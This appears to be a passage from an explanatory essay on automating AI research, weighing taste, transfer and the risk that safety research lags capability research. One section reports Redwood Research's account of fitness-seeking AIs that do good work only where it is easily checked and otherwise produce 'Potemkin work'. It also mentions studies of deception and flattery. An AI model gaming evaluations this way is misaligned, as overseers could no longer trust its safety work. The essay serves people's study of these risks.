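Handing judgements to AI saves time only if it makes them well enough. Suppose that in the 100-day project, AI makes the judgements in one day instead of ten, but its poor choices double the other work from 9 days to 18. The project still takes 19 days, the same as when people made the judgements. Leike notes that decisions based on taste take up very little of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. The formula therefore allows a very large speedup, but a poor decision that takes an hour to make can waste a month of computing.

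### Does progress depend on rare insights?

Anthropic responds that AI research rarely depends on great insights. It counts the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as one of the few, and says they arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, researchers who spend most of their time setting directions can oversee far more work than before, and AI development will keep accelerating. It also says taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later learns, as it did with explaining jokes.

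This is a reasonable account of how the field has worked, but it doesn't show that the incremental steps need little judgement. A team that sees a system break still has to decide which of many possible causes to investigate. Incremental progress also doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Anthropic acknowledges that the trends could level off and that getting past the slowdown might take a new idea.

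Greenblatt makes a more detailed case that AI research suits AI. His argument has three main steps:

1. **Practice.** Companies can turn small pieces of AI research into training tasks with automatic rewards. A model might have to train an image classifier on eight chips, for example, or find a bug that somebody planted in a training program.
2. **Accumulation.** Progress on such tasks is visible before the work is complete. A researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when it is halfway there, whereas a mathematician may not know whether a proof is close. Improvements also usually combine. Ten independent improvements of 7 per cent each would nearly double a program's efficiency.
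3. **Transfer.** Skills from the small tasks carry over to the larger ones that matter. Greenblatt expects this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence on that step is mixed. Studies of small models found that training on checkable problems helps most with related work and less with open-ended answers. Greenblatt points out that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even in areas that are hard to check. But companies also trained those models on human preferences and much else, so transfer can't account for all of the improvement.

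Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubts that such training would teach a model to find new ways of thinking. His example from AI is scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Greenblatt replies that AI is a shallow subject compared with mathematics, because a person can understand scaling laws quickly. This doesn't fully answer Patel, because an idea can be easy to understand and still hard to find. Patel also suggests that the easy ideas may have run out by 2030.

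Patel asks why, if intelligence speeds up AI research so much, researchers took so long to make models reason well. Greenblatt thinks they could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3 to reason step by step. He thinks it took so long because they had to get many small details right, run experiments without bugs and have enough computing power. He therefore worries less about a missing deep insight than about whether models will have a good researcher's practical intuition, such as knowing which settings to try. He says current models can already match mediocre researchers, but that mediocre research isn't very useful.

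His median forecast for the full automation of AI research is around 2031. After that, he expects four or five years' worth of progress within one year. He calculates that five years' worth would require about eight years' worth of improvements in methods, because a company's chip supply could not grow fast enough to contribute its usual share. The forecast is a personal judgement, and it depends heavily on transfer to the large experiments that he calls hard to verify.

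The philosopher Toby Ord objects that skills nobody can check may follow a lower curve than those developers can measure. Anthropic says that every capability it can *measure* has so far followed the same curve, which leaves its claim open to this objection. It counts code quality and success on open-ended tasks as measurable, but both measures depend on judgements by its staff or by Claude.

How much this matters depends on how fast judgement improves. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. Suppose judgement improves at the same rate but is now eight times behind. It will reach today's level of the measured skills after three doublings, or one year. If judgement instead doubles only once a year, measured skills will improve 64-fold in two years and judgement fourfold, so the gap between them will grow 16-fold. Hard-to-verify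 work delays self-improvement in the first case and becomes a growing share of the remaining work in the second.

There is little evidence to decide between the two. On the four TasteVal tasks with a hidden score, both Claude models did worse than when they could see the score, but the newer one was about nine times as efficient as the older one, compared with about eight times when the score was visible. That fits a curve that is lower but rises just as fast, though four tasks are far too few to establish it. These tasks also had a score, and no such comparison can include a skill that nobody can score.

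### Why safety research may fall behind

If AI speeds up only the checkable parts of research, fields with a smaller share of checkable work will fall behind. Suppose 10 per cent of capability research (work that makes AI systems more capable) and half of safety research stay at human speed, while the rest runs 10 times faster. One year would then produce 5.3 years' worth of capability research at the old pace, but only 1.8 years' worth of safety research. Nobody has measured these shares, so the example only illustrates how quickly a difference between them could open a gap.

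Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that the quality of safety research could suffer too. It describes AI systems whose main motive is to do well in training and evaluations. Such systems may not aim to harm anyone, but they try to do good work only where it can be easily checked. A flawed idea in capability research tends to show up when benchmark scores fail to rise, but a flawed safety plan can look convincing for much longer. The article calls work that only looks good "Potemkin work". A company could then fully automate capability research while its automated safety research remained too sloppy to be of much use.

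The article describes its analysis as speculative and notes that the sloppiness could have other causes. For example, a model may never have learned to do hard-to-check work well because its training gave no useful feedback on it. The article also mentions that sloppy AI work could help by slowing development, if safety depends mainly on people having enough time.

Its main remedy is to give better rewards for safety research, especially near the end of training. A reward-seeking system might need only a few examples, or even just an honest description in its prompt, to learn what earns rewards. Good feedback could then have much more effect, but somebody would still have to recognise good safety research to reward it.

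Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research helps to explain where that would be difficult. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up"** research aims to improve a clear measure, such as a model's loss. Capability research includes a lot of this.
- **Normal science** raises less exact questions, such as whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data. Experiments and mathematics help to correct mistakes.
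- **Conceptual research** offers no such test before people have to rely on it, so they can only think about it and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

The division depends on how work can be checked, not on how original it is. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity from conceptual research because people could evaluate it with mathematics and experiments.

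Carlsmith considers much alignment research to be normal science. For example, researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether a proposed method detects it. Carlsmith thinks such work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and sometimes has the advantage that experiments run at the speed of computers. In an online forum comment, Carlsmith adds that asking an honest AI for a testable alignment idea need not be very different from asking it for a better model design.

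The conceptual part worries him more. It includes working out how a future system might become dangerous and combining the available evidence to judge whether a system is safe. Mistakes here could also do more harm. A company can retry a failed training run, but it may not get another chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues show how such a judgement can go wrong even when every individual study is sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a reassuring study is twice as likely if the system is safe. One such study lowers the probability of danger to 33 per cent. Ten independent ones would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and would all be misleading if it were false, they may provide little more evidence than one. Someone who treated them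 as independent would then put the probability of danger at 0.1 per cent when it should be closer to 33 per cent.

AI could make such connections more common and harder to find, since copies of one model share the same training and can produce more studies than people can read. Capability researchers can make this mistake too, but they usually find out when they train the next model.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach them with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of assistance help people find them.

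### Safety work that already has a score

The more measurable part of safety research is already proving easy to automate. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deceiving users, flattering them and inventing facts. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on small models. A method had to improve several benchmarks at once without significantly harming the model's general abilities.

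On all ten problems, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the trained models over several turns.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also inflated by being the best of about 150 methods, while there were about four human ideas per problem.

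In this study, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. This suggests that people may not be needed to set directions within a well-defined problem, although Wen and colleagues found that different starting points helped their agents. People still chose the problems and benchmarks, which mattered because methods that the agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalise. Wen and colleagues also conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

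An evaluation can miss what it is meant to measure. Anthropic points out that the tests in Chen and colleagues' study are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. Nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which every leading model undergoes.

### Is judging safety research easier than doing it?

Leike hopes the less measurable part can be automated because he thinks judging research is generally easier than producing it. In his 2023 talk, he explained how AI assistance could make judging easier still. A person may be unable to find a subtle flaw in a large program but able to confirm it once an assistant points to the right line. If the same holds for alignment research, people can rely on any work whose flaws they would recognise when shown them. Assistants can also help people check the criticisms that assistants make. Leike acknowledged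 that it would be hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work people can't check directly.

Leike's 2026 essay argues that people only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That system could then work on aligning a superintelligence. People should be able to read and understand its research, since it would be at a human level and in their own field. The essay also lists research areas that already have a metric for progress, such as the performance gap recovered.

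These measures don't cover everything. In a post on X, Leike (2026) acknowledges that most alignment research is not very clear-cut and takes taste to evaluate. He says this is why Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak supervision, where progress would help people supervise such research. In the essay, he also reports that his team spent much of 2025 working on difficult tasks without clear criteria and made little progress.

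Jacob Pfau, who also worked on Bowkis and colleagues' paper, argues in a published reply to the essay that judging individual pieces of research is not the main difficulty. He makes three points about errors in fuzzy judgement (judgement without clear criteria).

The first is that the errors will be correlated. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they may all miss the same thing. This also weakens Leike's plan for AI assistance, because people can confirm a flaw only if an assistant finds it. Leike agreed that this is a real concern, but replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can adjust the models' instructions when they notice a shared error. However, training on human approval tends to leave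 errors that people don't notice, and those adjustments wouldn't correct them.

Pfau's second point is that all research involves fuzzy judgements, including work that looks easy to check. A model that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Nobody has time to check every such decision. Leike answered that most of them don't matter much. The disagreement is partly about how many do. If a project involves 200 judgements, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 13 per cent. If only five of them matter, the chance that those five are right is 95 per cent. But people would still need to work out which five to check, which is itself a fuzzy judgement.

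The third is that errors may become more common as models move beyond what people can do. Models now learn from human examples what a clear graph or a well-explained proof looks like. Where no such examples exist, training has to rely more on people's preferences between answers, which Pfau considers a much weaker guide. Leike replied that automating research at a human level doesn't require going far beyond human ability, and that companies can collect suitable examples from alignment researchers. He didn't say how to go much further, which he expects the automated researchers to work out.

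Pfau doubts that the automated researchers will stay easy to understand for long. A model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week could develop a sense of what is worth pursuing that it can't explain to people, much as experienced scientists do over a career. The company would then have to let the model follow a taste that nobody can check, or limit it to directions that people understand and accept slower progress. With the second choice, human judgement would remain a bottleneck, however fast the rest of the research became.
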